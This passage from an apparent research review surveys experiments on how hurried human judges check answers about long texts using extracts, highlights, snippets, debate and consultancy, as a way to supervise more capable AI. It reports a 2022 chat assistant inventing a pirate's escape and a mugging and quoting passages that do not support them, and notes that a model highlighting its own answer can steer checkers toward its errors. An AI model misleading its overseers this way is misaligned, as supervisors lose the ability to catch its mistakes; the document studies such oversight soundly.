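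Participants who could open the full article did so for 73% of their judgments, after looking at the paragraph for an average of 12.5 seconds. Those judgments took 52.7 seconds, compared with 13.2 seconds when they decided from the paragraph alone. They may have opened the harder articles, so the extra reading may not explain the whole difference. But they clearly wanted the full text even when it slowed them down. After trying every version, 48% preferred the one with both full articles and a search engine. Only 16% preferred paragraphs alone, even though they had found the most with that version. Extracts may therefore save much less time when the full text is one click away.

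### Highlighting within a text

A program can also mark the important passages and leave everything else in place. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoT* with 63 students who checked answers from AI models released in 2024. In HoT, short for "highlighted chain of thought", the model highlights key facts in the question and uses matching colours where its written reasoning relies on them. Half of the questions were arithmetic problems and half were reading-comprehension questions from the DROP dataset. Each student judged ten answers as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same questions and answers without them.

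Students took an average of 47.3 seconds with highlights and 62.4 seconds without, a saving of 24%. They accepted 84.5% of correct answers with highlights, up from 78.8%, but rejected only 54.8% of wrong answers, down from 72.2%. Half of the answers were wrong by design, which puts overall accuracy at about 69.7% with highlights and 75.5% without.

The evidence that accuracy fell on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that it rose on correct ones. If the published spreads are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about the same size, the fall is about 2.6 standard errors and the rise is less than one. Students may also have saved some of the time by checking answers less carefully before accepting them.

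Nguyen and colleagues note that models are usually right more than half the time, and they estimate that highlights would improve overall accuracy on real datasets. By their figures, accuracy improves when more than about 75% of answers are correct. But overall accuracy is a poor guide for someone whose job is to catch errors. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, highlights would raise the number of right decisions from about 78 to 82, but accepting every answer would produce 90. Highlights would also raise the number of wrong answers accepted from about three to between four and five.

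If the selection misses a relevant sentence, a judge can still find it in a highlighted text but not in an extract. A hurried judge may not read the unmarked parts, though. Highlighting is also likely to save less time than extraction, because the whole text stays on the screen.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights, so if it misinterpreted a question, it could highlight facts that fitted its mistake. SUMMAC's programs did not produce answers of their own. The rise in accepted errors may therefore come more from letting the answering model choose the highlights than from highlighting itself. The same risk applies to extracts that a model selects to support its own answer.

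### From relevance to comprehension

The time savings from document review carry over only partly to reading comprehension, because judging an answer can require more of the text. Zhang told participants to count an article as relevant if any part of it was relevant, so one relevant paragraph was enough for a "yes", however long the article. An inference question may depend on several passages, and a reader may need still more of the text to rule out a plausible wrong option.

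A single sentence can be enough to judge a document's relevance. In a simulation without human readers, Zhang compared judgments based on one selected sentence per document with judgments based on full documents. After making twice as many judgments as there were relevant documents, the simulated reviewer had found 71% of the relevant documents using single sentences and 72% using full documents. The simulation used imperfect labels to decide whether a sentence was relevant, and a real person would find some sentences hard to interpret. By contrast, most of the RACE exam questions that Wang and colleagues' annotators examined needed evidence from at least two sentences.

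SUMMAC included a separate test of whether summaries contained the answers to questions. Three evaluators wrote questions about each topic, marked the answers in 30 articles per topic, and checked whether each summary included them with enough context. For a topic on prison overcrowding, one question was which facilities, by name, were overcrowded. The highest-scoring summaries were the longest, at 35% to 40% of the article. That is about twice the 17% in the main result on relevance, even though the questions were factual and required no inference. However, the programs were given the topic but not the questions, so a program that chose passages for a particular question might need less text.

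The most direct test of comprehension comes from *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance* (Morris, Kasper and Adams, 1992), which compared how well people understood original documents and condensed versions, including extracts made by a fairly simple computer algorithm. It found no difference and concluded that a condensed version can be as informative as the original. However, the study could have missed a real difference, just as SUMMAC's main comparison could have missed a drop of nearly 0.10 in F-score. The result also applies only to comprehension, not to reading speed.

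Missing text can also lead to different mistakes in document review and answer checking. SUMMAC's analysts overlooked more relevant articles as the extracts got shorter. Missed relevant articles made up 26% of their decisions with full articles and 35% with 10% extracts, while wrongly accepted irrelevant articles stayed at 7% to 8%. The analysts seem to have assumed that an article was irrelevant when they saw nothing about the topic. Goyal and colleagues' participants, by contrast, often accepted a wrong answer because the paragraph they saw supported part of it. People who accept a wrong answer may then act on it, which is a different risk from having an incomplete collection of documents.

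## Answering long-story questions against the clock

People who have too little time to read a long story, and no selected passages to help them, answer about half of its four-option questions correctly. Careful readers get more than nine in ten right. Selected passages can help a hurried judge only by closing some of that gap. The best measurements of both figures come from QuALITY, so how its makers chose, paid and timed their readers affects every later experiment that uses its questions.

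### How QuALITY's writers and readers worked

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers through a freelancing site, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each read all of it and wrote ten questions. Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that met three conditions. Most careful readers had to agree with the writer's answer, most had to find the question clear and answerable, and most hurried readers had to get it wrong. About four in ten questions earned the bonus.

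Writers worked in rounds and got detailed feedback after each one, including which wrong option careful readers had found most tempting. So they had a financial incentive and the information to get better at writing questions that a quick search can't answer.

The readers were 45 online workers who had passed a qualifying test that about 70% of candidates failed. The same pool of workers did both the careful test and the hurried one. In the careful test, they read a text without a time limit and answered all 20 questions on it, earning a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

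The hurried test is speed validation. Each worker answered ten questions on different texts, and each question went through the same steps:

1. The worker reads the question and its four options for as long as they like, without seeing the text.
2. The worker presses a button and the text appears for 40 seconds. During this time, they can skim it or search it for keywords.
3. The text disappears, and the worker has 5 seconds left to choose an option. No choice counts as a wrong answer.

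Five people answered each question this way and earned a 20-cent bonus for every correct answer. A set of ten questions took 11 to 12 minutes, or about 70 seconds per question, including the time spent reading it.

Workers got 48.2% of the writers' questions right. One question in each set was a check that the researchers designed to be answerable in forty seconds, such as who speaks a particular line of dialogue, and workers got 83.8% of these right. Forty seconds is therefore usually enough to find a sentence and answer from it, and the 36-point difference comes mostly from what the writers' questions require.

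It is less clear how much the 40 seconds with the text contributed to the 48.2%. Pang and colleagues did not test people without the text, but people would probably score above the 25% expected from random guessing. Their best language model, a 2021 system far weaker than today's, got 43.3% from the question and options alone. It had trained on thousands of similar questions, so people might not match it, but the hurried readers probably got some answers right without using anything from the story.

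The published ceilings of 93.5% on all questions and 89.1% on HARD ones are based on majority votes of three new readers on 367 questions from 20 texts. Individual readers in the main careful test agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time. This is a better estimate of one careful reader's accuracy, but it is slightly too high because the readers' own votes helped decide the official answers.

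### Why HARD is a relative label

A question counts as HARD if at least three of its five hurried readers got it wrong. The label depends on the question, who the five readers were, and how long they had.

The readers' average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the readers developed better ways of searching. The team also removed some workers for low accuracy, mostly in the early rounds, which may explain part of the rise. But the writers were getting feedback over the same period and had a reason to make their questions harder, so the readers may have improved more than their accuracy did.

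A simplified calculation shows how much the round could affect a question's label, assuming that all questions are equally difficult and the five readers answer independently. The chance that at least three of the five are wrong is 69% if each reader is right 39.5% of the time, as in the first round, and 35% if each is right 58.4% of the time, as in the last. A question would therefore be about twice as likely to be labeled HARD in the first round as in the last. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller, but some probably got their label because of the round in which they appeared.

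Five answers are also too few to classify a question reliably. A question that half of hurried readers can answer has an even chance of being labeled HARD, and one that every reader has to guess at random still goes unlabeled about 10% of the time.

By definition, HARD questions are ones that the five original readers answered correctly at most 40% of the time. Some questions got the label by chance, so a new group of equally hurried readers should score higher on the HARD set. A researcher who gave new judges some extracts and compared their scores with the original readers' scores would therefore see an improvement even if the extracts were useless. Parrish and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their own group of judges with the story alone.

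The share of HARD questions also varies by source, from 55% for the fiction to 40% for articles from the magazine *Slate* and 26% for the other non-fiction. The form of the question matters much less. "What", "why" and "how" questions are about equally common among HARD and easy questions. Careful readers also thought that HARD questions needed only slightly more of the text. For example, "What is Russell's greatest fear?" is easy, while "How does Sara feel about the Chevrolet ad?" is HARD. A search for "Chevrolet" should find the ad quickly, but the right answer is that Sara regrets reacting to the ad before watching all of it. A hurried reader could easily find her first reaction and stop there.

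### Five minutes instead of 45 seconds

In Bowman and colleagues' five-minute test, people working unaided answered 48.6% of questions correctly, almost the same as the 48.2% in speed validation, although they had nearly seven times as long. The team hired five people through a data-labelling company to answer 100 questions each and published results for four of them. Combining their answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy only to 50.0%. Their average confidence was 38%, so they seem to have known they were struggling.

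The extra minutes may have helped so little partly because they still left most of the story unread. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, tracked the eye movements of 39 people who had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read short English texts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 83% with 90 seconds and 59% with 30. People read only 16% faster with 30 seconds than with 90, at 192 words per minute instead of 166. They also skipped more words and went back to earlier ones less often. Skimming and searching cover more of a text than ordinary reading, but a person reading a 5,000-word story at 192 words per minute would get through only about 130 words in 40 seconds and 960 words, about a fifth of the story, in five minutes.

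Motivation and practice probably mattered too. Pang and colleagues' workers earned a bonus for each correct answer, and many had months to improve how they searched, while Bowman and colleagues paid by the hour with no reward for accuracy. In the last round of speed validation, Pang and colleagues' workers scored 58.4% in 45 seconds, about ten points more than Bowman and colleagues' four participants scored in five minutes, so a time limit alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

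Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth participant, who scored 89% without help, from their results. Their experiment needed an assistant that knew more than the participants but less than an expert, to imitate the problem of supervising a more capable system. Someone who scores 89% alone has little to learn from an assistant that scores 67% at best. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the participant, they thought this person was an unusually good speed-reader. Finishing a 5,000-word story in five minutes means reading 1,000 words per minute, which is three to six times the normal speed by the researchers' own estimate of reading time.

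Excluding the fifth participant for a high score makes sense in a study of supervision, but it lowers the average and so understates what people can do in five minutes. With that person included, unaided accuracy would be about 57%, still well below the assistant's best score. This reader would find very few QuALITY questions hard with a five-minute limit, but a sample of five is too small to show how common such readers are.

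### What a chat assistant added

The same participants had first answered a separate set of 100 questions, again with a five-minute limit, with help from a chat assistant, a 2022 language model that had the full story available. The four participants in the published results averaged 76.8%, and their weighted vote reached 86.0%. The assistant alone scored 59.2% when it answered directly and 66.9% when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a second model picked the best attempt. People working with the assistant did better than either did alone, and their average confidence of 75% was close to their accuracy.

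Bowman and colleagues told participants the right answer after every question, but real supervisors would not have those answers. This feedback could have taught participants when to trust the assistant, although their accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the work.

The assistant was useful partly because it could find extracts. One participant's most reliable method was to ask it a question and then request a quote from the story containing the answer. Others searched the story for distinctive terms the assistant had mentioned, such as "radium gun". Participants found it more useful for facts than for interpretation. When a question was about a story's message, for example, the assistant was more likely to invent things or build on weak hints in the text.

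The quotes were not always good evidence. One question asks how a night in a pleasure palace harmed a space patrolman named Dennis, apart from the expense. When a participant asked for the relevant excerpt, the assistant replied that the visit had allowed a pirate to escape. It supported this with a passage that doesn't mention the pirate, in which Dennis thinks about a woman's letter while a dancer performs. The participant then asked whether anyone mugs Dennis in the story, which was one of the wrong options. The assistant said yes and described a space battle.

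The experiment can't show how much of the 28-point improvement came from quotes and how much from the assistant's summaries and opinions. The improvement was also smaller than the 40-point difference between the excluded participant and the other four, so the choice of reader could have mattered more than access to the assistant.

### Longer documents

More recent tests use documents too long for almost anyone to read in the time available. In *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), 24 reviewers with university backgrounds answered 503 four-option questions on documents with a median length of 54,000 words. They could use search tools and, after 15 minutes, answer "I don't know". They were right 53.7% of the time.

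Most reviewers stopped well before the 15-minute limit, though their results are often described as accuracy under that limit. The median time was between 5 and 13 minutes for every type of document. Reviewers chose "I don't know" for only 8% of questions, so on about five in six of the questions they missed, they had chosen a wrong option. They earned a fixed fee of 25 yuan per question, which gave them a reason to settle for the first plausible answer.

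The way the team selected questions also lowered the score. If a reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer to be made harder. This happened to about 7% of submissions. Counting those quick answers as correct would raise accuracy to roughly 57%.

The published difference between easy and hard questions is even more misleading, because the reviewers' own results helped define the two groups. Reviewers scored 100% on easy questions and 25.1% on hard ones, but a question counted as hard only if its reviewer had failed to solve it within ten minutes and at least two of three AI models had also got it wrong. Hurried readers' mistakes define HARD in QuALITY in much the same way.

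Results for particular kinds of document are more informative, although the numbers of questions are small.

| Task in *LongBench v2* | Questions | Median length in words | Median time in minutes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about a novel | 30 | 72,000 | 8.5 | 47% |
| Culprit or motive in a detective novel | 22 | 70,000 | 9.3 | 64% |
| Order of events in a novel | 20 | 96,000 | 9.4 | 75% |
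| One legal document | 19 | 15,000 | 13.1 | 53% |
| One academic paper or textbook | 44 | 14,000 | 7.3 | 50% |
| Several academic papers or textbooks | 50 | 27,000 | 6.1 | 22% |

Reviewers correctly answered 43 of the 72 questions about novels (60%), spending about nine minutes on each question. At 250 words per minute, they could read only about 3% of a typical novel in the set in that time. They did better when they had to put events in order, perhaps because they could search for each event and compare where it appeared. They did worst when they had to combine information from several academic texts, even though these were much shorter than the novels.

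Length is a poor guide to difficulty in other tests too. In *Ref-Long* (2025), two PhD students solved most of 50 tasks on inputs of about 24,000 tokens, taking an average of 124 seconds per task. The tasks involve finding which parts of the input refer to something, so the students did not have to understand all of it. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) reports results for six groups who each answered 50 questions about financial documents. One group spent about 11 minutes per question and scored 92%. Another spent about 10 minutes per question on shorter documents and scored zero. The groups worked on different subjects and in two languages, so these figures don't isolate the effect of time, but they show that ten minutes can be enough for some kinds of question and not for others.

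*MERRIN* (2026) gives the clearest recent estimate of how much extra time improves accuracy. People searched the web for evidence in text and other media and answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. Counting every answer that took more than five minutes as wrong reduces this to 59.2%. But the participants had no five-minute limit. If they had known they had only five minutes, they could have searched differently or guessed, and some guesses would have been right.

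Finding an answer can also be much harder than recognising one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, asked people questions about sets of long documents. They typically got 40% to 60% right at the first attempt, but largely agreed with the correct answers once they saw them. This seems only partly encouraging for someone checking an AI system's answers, because they must also reject wrong answers, which is harder. Goyal and colleagues' participants accepted almost 90% of correct answers, but also about half of the wrong ones.

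Professionals already make judgments this way. Legal experts in *JudgmentBench* (2026) were asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even when the documents ran to more than 100 pages. They could skim or search, and the researchers did not think most evaluations required reading a document in full. That may be true, but the QuALITY results are a reason to test it, because hurried readers there did much worse than careful ones on questions that looked straightforward.

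*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, comes closest to measuring what people gain when someone else finds the right pages. Its questions require finding and combining figures from 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Three people worked on 30 questions, first with the whole archive and then with the exact pages they needed. Their average time per question fell from 31.4 to 19.2 minutes, and their accuracy rose from 34.6% to 51.1%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but having the right pages seems to have made people both faster and more accurate. Even with those pages, they still had to read complicated tables and do the calculations.

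## Adding selected snippets to a long story under a time limit

When judges have little time to answer questions about a long story, snippets make them somewhat faster and more accurate, but they are still far less accurate than careful readers. In an experiment that Parrish and colleagues published in April 2022, judges with 90 seconds per question were right about 67% of the time with the story alone and about 73% of the time when they also had snippets. Adding written arguments for each answer didn't improve accuracy further. A follow-up in October 2022 used better judges, gave them more time, and let them decline to answer, but the arguments still didn't help.

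### How the writers chose snippets

The team hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read each story in full. For each question, a writer defended one assigned option with an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three snippets. Writers argued for the two options independently, without responding to each other. Nobody told them which option was right until the judges had finished, though someone who has read a story will usually know. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a right answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded to choose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Writers assigned a wrong answer therefore had a good reason to look for misleading passages.

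Writers picked an average of 2.4 snippets per option, so a judge saw about five for each question. Even if every snippet were the full 250 characters, together they would make up only about 4% of a typical story.

The team kept a question only if it had a tempting wrong option, meaning one that at least three of the five people in speed validation had chosen or that more than half of the careful readers had named the best wrong option. Questions that met the first condition are HARD by definition, but those that met only the second may not be.

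Writers chose snippets to support an argument that cited them by number, but some judges saw the snippets without the argument. Snippets chosen to make sense on their own might have helped those judges more.

### A question about a retired space pilot

The paper's example comes from *Spaceman on a Spree*, a science fiction story by Mack Reynolds from the early 1960s. Its hero, space pilot Seymour "Si" Pond, retires after six trips and goes to Manhattan to celebrate. The question asks what clearly showed that Si was humble. The correct answer is that he didn't realise he would be a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar. The distractor is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch.

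The snippets for the right option all come from the bar scene. Si sips a drink and remembers dreaming of such places when he was alone in his spacecraft. A woman notices his space pin, and her sudden interest disconcerts him. She then marvels at meeting Seymour Pond, which gratifies him. No snippet states that Si had not expected anyone to recognise him, so a judge has to infer it from his surprise.

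The snippets for the distractor show a man with modest wants. Si doesn't share other people's idea of a decent income, would rather retire on little money than make more trips, and would have preferred something more tangible than a watch. Neither these passages nor the accompanying argument describes how Si behaved at the banquet, though the passages look relevant because wanting little is a kind of humility.

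Searching the story for keywords could make matters worse. In the opening lines, Reynolds mentions the gold watch, its "quaintness" and the banquet within a few sentences. The watch is quaint because the wearer's movements wind it, but a judge who searched for "quaint" and glanced at the result could easily think it confirmed the distractor. The snippets at least showed the judge the bar scene, and the judge could click on a snippet to read it in context.

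### Ninety seconds with the story

The judges were 194 online workers who had scored at least 90% on a test with short passages. They read the question and the two options for as long as they liked and then started a 90-second timer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both options, and some saw the snippets and the arguments. When the time ran out, the text disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right.

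Three judges answered each question in each condition. The judges rotated through the conditions in random order and never saw the same question twice, so differences between the conditions are unlikely to come from differences between judges. The paper's appendix breaks down their accuracy by how the distractor had qualified.

| Who found the distractor tempting | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
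|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions had a distractor that tempted both groups. Depending on how the other questions divide, overall accuracy was 65% to 69% with the story alone, 73% to 74% with snippets added, and 70% to 71% with both snippets and arguments added.

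Snippets therefore added between 4.5 and 7.5 points. The published dataset has 1,472 questions, which means about 4,400 answers per condition. Sampling error in a difference between conditions should be only one or two points, so the improvement is very probably real. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by two or three points, which could be chance or a small harm.

If careful readers score about 90%, the snippets closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between hurried and careful reading. The true share is probably a little lower, because the 90% figure comes from questions with four options instead of two.

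Snippets helped most, by 9.8 points, when only careful readers had found the distractor tempting, and least, by 3.8 points, when only hurried readers had. Judges with the story alone did best on the distractors that had fooled people in speed validation. Parrish and colleagues had expected them to do worst on those, since the two tasks are so similar, and have no compelling explanation for the result. Luck may play a part, as it does in the HARD label, because some distractors will have attracted three of the five hurried readers by chance. Careful readers may also tend to pick distractors that are close in meaning to the right answer. Seeing the evidence for both options side by side might help judges tell them apart, which is hard to do with a keyword search.

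Snippets cut the median time by 22%, from 69 seconds to 54, but this figure doesn't include the improvement in accuracy from 67% to 73%. A correction for guessing like the one for SUMMAC suggests that judges knew the answer to about 34% of the questions without snippets and about 46% with them. Snippets therefore cut the time per answer that judges actually knew by between roughly 37% and 48%. This estimate is rough because it combines median times with average accuracy.

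Judges who saw the arguments had up to 1,000 extra characters to read, which would take about 40 seconds at a normal pace. They took only three seconds longer than judges who saw just the snippets. Many of them must have skimmed or skipped the arguments, or read them instead of the story.

Judges could still read the full story, so it is unclear whether they got the information they needed from the snippets themselves or used the snippets to find the right part of the story. Someone checking an AI answer against a document they can open would benefit in both ways, but someone who has only the quotes would benefit only in the first.

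The results also depend on who selects the snippets. The writers knew the whole story, whereas a program or person who had only searched it might miss the best passages. But half of the snippets came from writers defending a wrong answer. A neutral selector with the same knowledge might have helped judges more, so 73% is not an upper limit on what good selection can achieve.

### One minute or two

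Results from a smaller group of judges suggest that the exact time limit mattered little. These 55 workers had passed a harder test and judged the arguments while the writers were still producing them. In the first round, they had 60 seconds per question. Several complained that this was too short to read the arguments, so the team allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round, but accuracy rose only very slightly. In the third round, judges had 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 for the other half, and they tended to do slightly worse with 120.

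Where extra time helped, it helped most when judges had only the story. That would fit the idea that snippets partly replace searching, so their advantage should shrink as judges get more time to search. But the differences were small, and the range of time limits was narrow.

Most of the main group's judges also answered before their 90 seconds were up, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Judges had an incentive to move on because the next question could earn them another bonus, and a longer limit wouldn't help much if they still answered early.

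### Why judges relied on snippets more than arguments

In a survey after the experiment, 91 judges described how they had worked. When snippets were available, judges who reported reading them were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. There was no such difference for reading the arguments. Judges who read the snippets may have been more careful in general, so the survey doesn't prove that reading them helped, but it is consistent with the main result.

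Of the 91 judges, 51 used the arguments and 21 ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Ignoring the arguments is reasonable when half of them support a wrong answer, but it means the average result includes many people for whom the arguments were only extra text. Still, the judges who used the arguments did no better than those who didn't, so distrust can't be the whole explanation.

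Judges could recognise snippets that had nothing to do with the question. About a tenth of the tasks were attention checks. In the conditions with snippets, the researchers made these by giving the wrong option snippets from a different question. For judges with the story alone, the checks were easily searchable questions. The median judge got 88.9% of the checks right, counting both kinds. Judges had trouble with passages that were relevant but misleading, like those about Si's modest income.

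Each extra snippet supporting an option also made judges 2.8 points more likely to choose it when there were no arguments, and 4.2 points more likely when there were. These estimates combine right and wrong options. Without arguments, going from one snippet to three would shift choices by about 5.6 points, which is about as much as snippets improved accuracy overall. Longer arguments also made judges more likely to choose an option, but the effect was weaker, at 1.2 points for every ten extra words. Arguments for right answers were not longer than those for wrong ones.

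The snippet effect may partly reflect sound reasoning, because an answer supported by three good snippets often has a better case than an answer supported by one. But a writer can also add a weak snippet just to make a case look stronger. Showing the same number of snippets for every answer would remove that advantage, though it would sometimes leave out real evidence.

### Counter-arguments and the option to abstain

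Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other, so readers had to find the flaws in both without help. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), reused the stories, questions and arguments. New writers attacked each argument and could add extra snippets.

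In one example from the follow-up, a reply added better evidence. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right option is to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the distractor is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted a line that fits either option, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is decisive, but no snippet could show it. In the second round, the writer attacking the distractor found a better passage, where the machine explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

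The team also chose its judges more carefully this time. They hired 32 freelancers, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In the main test, judges had the story and snippets, with or without arguments, and up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered once, then saw the second round of material and answered again. Judges who weren't given arguments presumably saw only the new snippets in the second round.

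Judges answered on a seven-point slider, and leaving it in the middle counted as abstaining. At first, the bonuses made it worth answering if a judge was at least about 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several explained that they didn't like to seem indecisive. For later questions, the researchers raised this threshold to about 75% and assured judges that abstaining often would not disqualify them.

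The table gives both sets of results. The last column is calculated from the published rates and leaves out abstentions.

| Judgment and material | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, snippets | 60% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| First, snippets and arguments | 60% | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| First, snippets | 75% | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
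| First, snippets and arguments | 75% | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Second, snippets | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Second, snippets and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Second, snippets | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Second, snippets and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

With the original bonuses, judges who saw arguments were correct slightly less often and wrong slightly more often than those who saw only snippets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the counter-arguments changed almost nothing, so the lack of replies doesn't explain why arguments had failed in April. Poor writing is also an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers read four of the stories and rated every argument and counter-argument on them out of 10, the averages were above 7 for both right and wrong answers.

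The stronger incentive to abstain made judges more cautious but not much more reliable. For judges with snippets, wrong answers at the first judgment fell from 17.1% to 13.7%, while correct answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3%. About 77% of the additional answers they withheld would have been correct, only slightly below their usual 81%, so they had little idea which of their answers were wrong. They abstained on almost a quarter of the questions and still got 18% of the rest wrong.

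Judges with arguments seemed to choose better when to abstain. At the first judgment, they gave up 1.7 correct answers for each wrong one they avoided, and after the counter-arguments they gave up about one. Perhaps reading a good case for each side showed them which questions were in doubt. If so, arguments would be useful even if they don't raise accuracy. But the evidence is weak. The researchers found no reliable interaction between arguments and incentives, and the stronger incentive came later in the experiment, when judges had more practice and different questions.

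The value of abstaining depends on how much harm a mistake does. For judges who had only snippets at the first judgment, the extra caution is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may well be true for a question about a contract clause, but probably not for a trivia question.

The published statistics imply that only 13 judges had complete data, which limits all of these comparisons. The study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points between snippets and arguments.

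The follow-up can't show how much the snippets helped, because every judge in the main test had them. The researchers saw no need for a group without snippets, since the April experiment had already found a benefit. It is therefore unknown whether snippets still help skilled judges who have five minutes with the story. Judges in the April experiment, who could not abstain, got about 73% right with snippets. If the follow-up's judges had guessed whenever they abstained, they would have scored about 79%. Either the extra time or the better judges could explain the difference.

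The pilot came closer to measuring whether snippets can replace the story. Its 32 judges first answered without the story or a time limit, and some of them had only snippets. The paper reports how long the 16 best judges took at that stage, but not how accurate they were. Their median was 73 seconds for the first judgment and 56 seconds for the second, with snippets and arguments counted together. They then spent a median of 117 seconds with the story.

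### How much the time limit explains

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) described the April experiment to other AI safety researchers on the AI Alignment Forum. Bowman, the senior researcher on both studies, explained that the larger aim was to get reliable answers to hard questions about a long text without anyone spending about 20 minutes reading it. The team had used human writers because the language models of the time handled long texts badly. If arguments from skilled people didn't help, arguments from those models were unlikely to do better.

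One commenter asked whether a question with good arguments for two answers was just a bad question. Bowman replied that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, but readers couldn't reliably tell which one under the time limit. Bowman also said that a single round of arguments probably requires an extremely careful judge, which the time limit ruled out.

The follow-up gives some reason to doubt that time was the main obstacle. Its judges had more than three times as long, and the arguments still didn't help. Judges also seldom ran out of time. In the pilot, three-quarters of the selected judges' answers took 195 seconds or less, out of the 300 allowed with the story. Still, judges who could win a bonus by answering and moving on may never have read the arguments as closely as Bowman had in mind, however much time they had.

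Michael and colleagues suggest that access to the story was a bigger problem, because a judge who can learn enough by skimming has little reason to pay attention to what the writers provide. Their own judges never saw the story, and were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one expert. This explanation fits the results for arguments better than those for snippets, since snippets helped judges who could skim. Michael and colleagues also changed several other things, such as letting judges question the debaters, so comparing the studies doesn't show which change mattered.

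The questions may be another obstacle. Parrish and colleagues examined a sample and found two broad kinds. In some, one answer is true and the other plainly false, so a writer defending the true one can point to the facts. Others ask for an interpretation, for example of a story's mood, and both answers can be partly right. The researchers suspect that these interpretive questions are why reading-comprehension questions are so difficult to debate.

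Beth Barnes, who had run similar experiments on short stories, replied to Bowman's post that people often can't quote the evidence for what a story implies because they can't say which words gave them that impression. Barnes added that in other cases the evidence consists of many passages that each count for a little. A writer would then need to show perhaps ten quotes and explain that they add up, but writers in the April experiment could choose at most three. Barnes still guessed that the main problem here was the shortness of the debates, and Paul Christiano, another researcher who had worked on debate, strongly suspected that longer ones could handle these questions. After the follow-up also failed, Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate, but no longer for this task with so little time and discussion.

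## Judging from quotes chosen by opposing experts

Judges who haven't read a long story can still answer most hard questions about it if two opposing experts argue and quote from it. In two experiments, judges chose the right one of two answers 84% and 88% of the time. With a single expert, who defended a wrong answer in half of the sessions, judges were right 74% and 78% of the time. The judges always read arguments along with the quotes, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the quotes themselves.

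### What a judge sees in a debate

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University from February to August 2023. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The experiment used only questions from QuALITY's HARD set that every careful reader had answered correctly and that careful readers thought needed more than a sentence or two of context. This excluded questions that a single quote could settle, so the remaining ones were harder to answer from extracts than most HARD questions.

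The judge first reads the question and two answer options and gives a probability for each. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. In each round, a debater can write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge replies with questions or comments, updates the probabilities, and either ends the debate or asks for another round. A side panel lists all the quotes so far in the order they appear in the story, which helps the judge piece the plot together.

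Participants competed for the best average score, which for judges was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

p is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who immediately gives both options 50% scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so the score penalizes overconfidence heavily. The penalty for continuing is small enough that, for a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worthwhile if it is likely to raise that to 92%.

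In consultancies, the single expert could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge could see as much text as in a debate.

### More quoted text, fewer right answers

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human expert. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Consultancies began only in June, when some participants had changed, but correcting for differences between judges barely affected the result (p = 0.049).

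Michael and colleagues estimated an accuracy ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of whether the official answers were right. They did not measure judges' accuracy without quotes or arguments. If that accuracy was between 50% and 60%, the retained gain was 74% to 80% in debates and 43% to 56% in consultancies. The debate figure is close to what people retained from selected sentences on the short RACE and DREAM passages, although the debate judges also saw arguments.

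The team also ran sessions with GPT-4, a 2023 language model, in place of the human experts. The table covers all four kinds of session. Its figures for the amount of quoted text are calculated from published averages and leave out repeated quotes.

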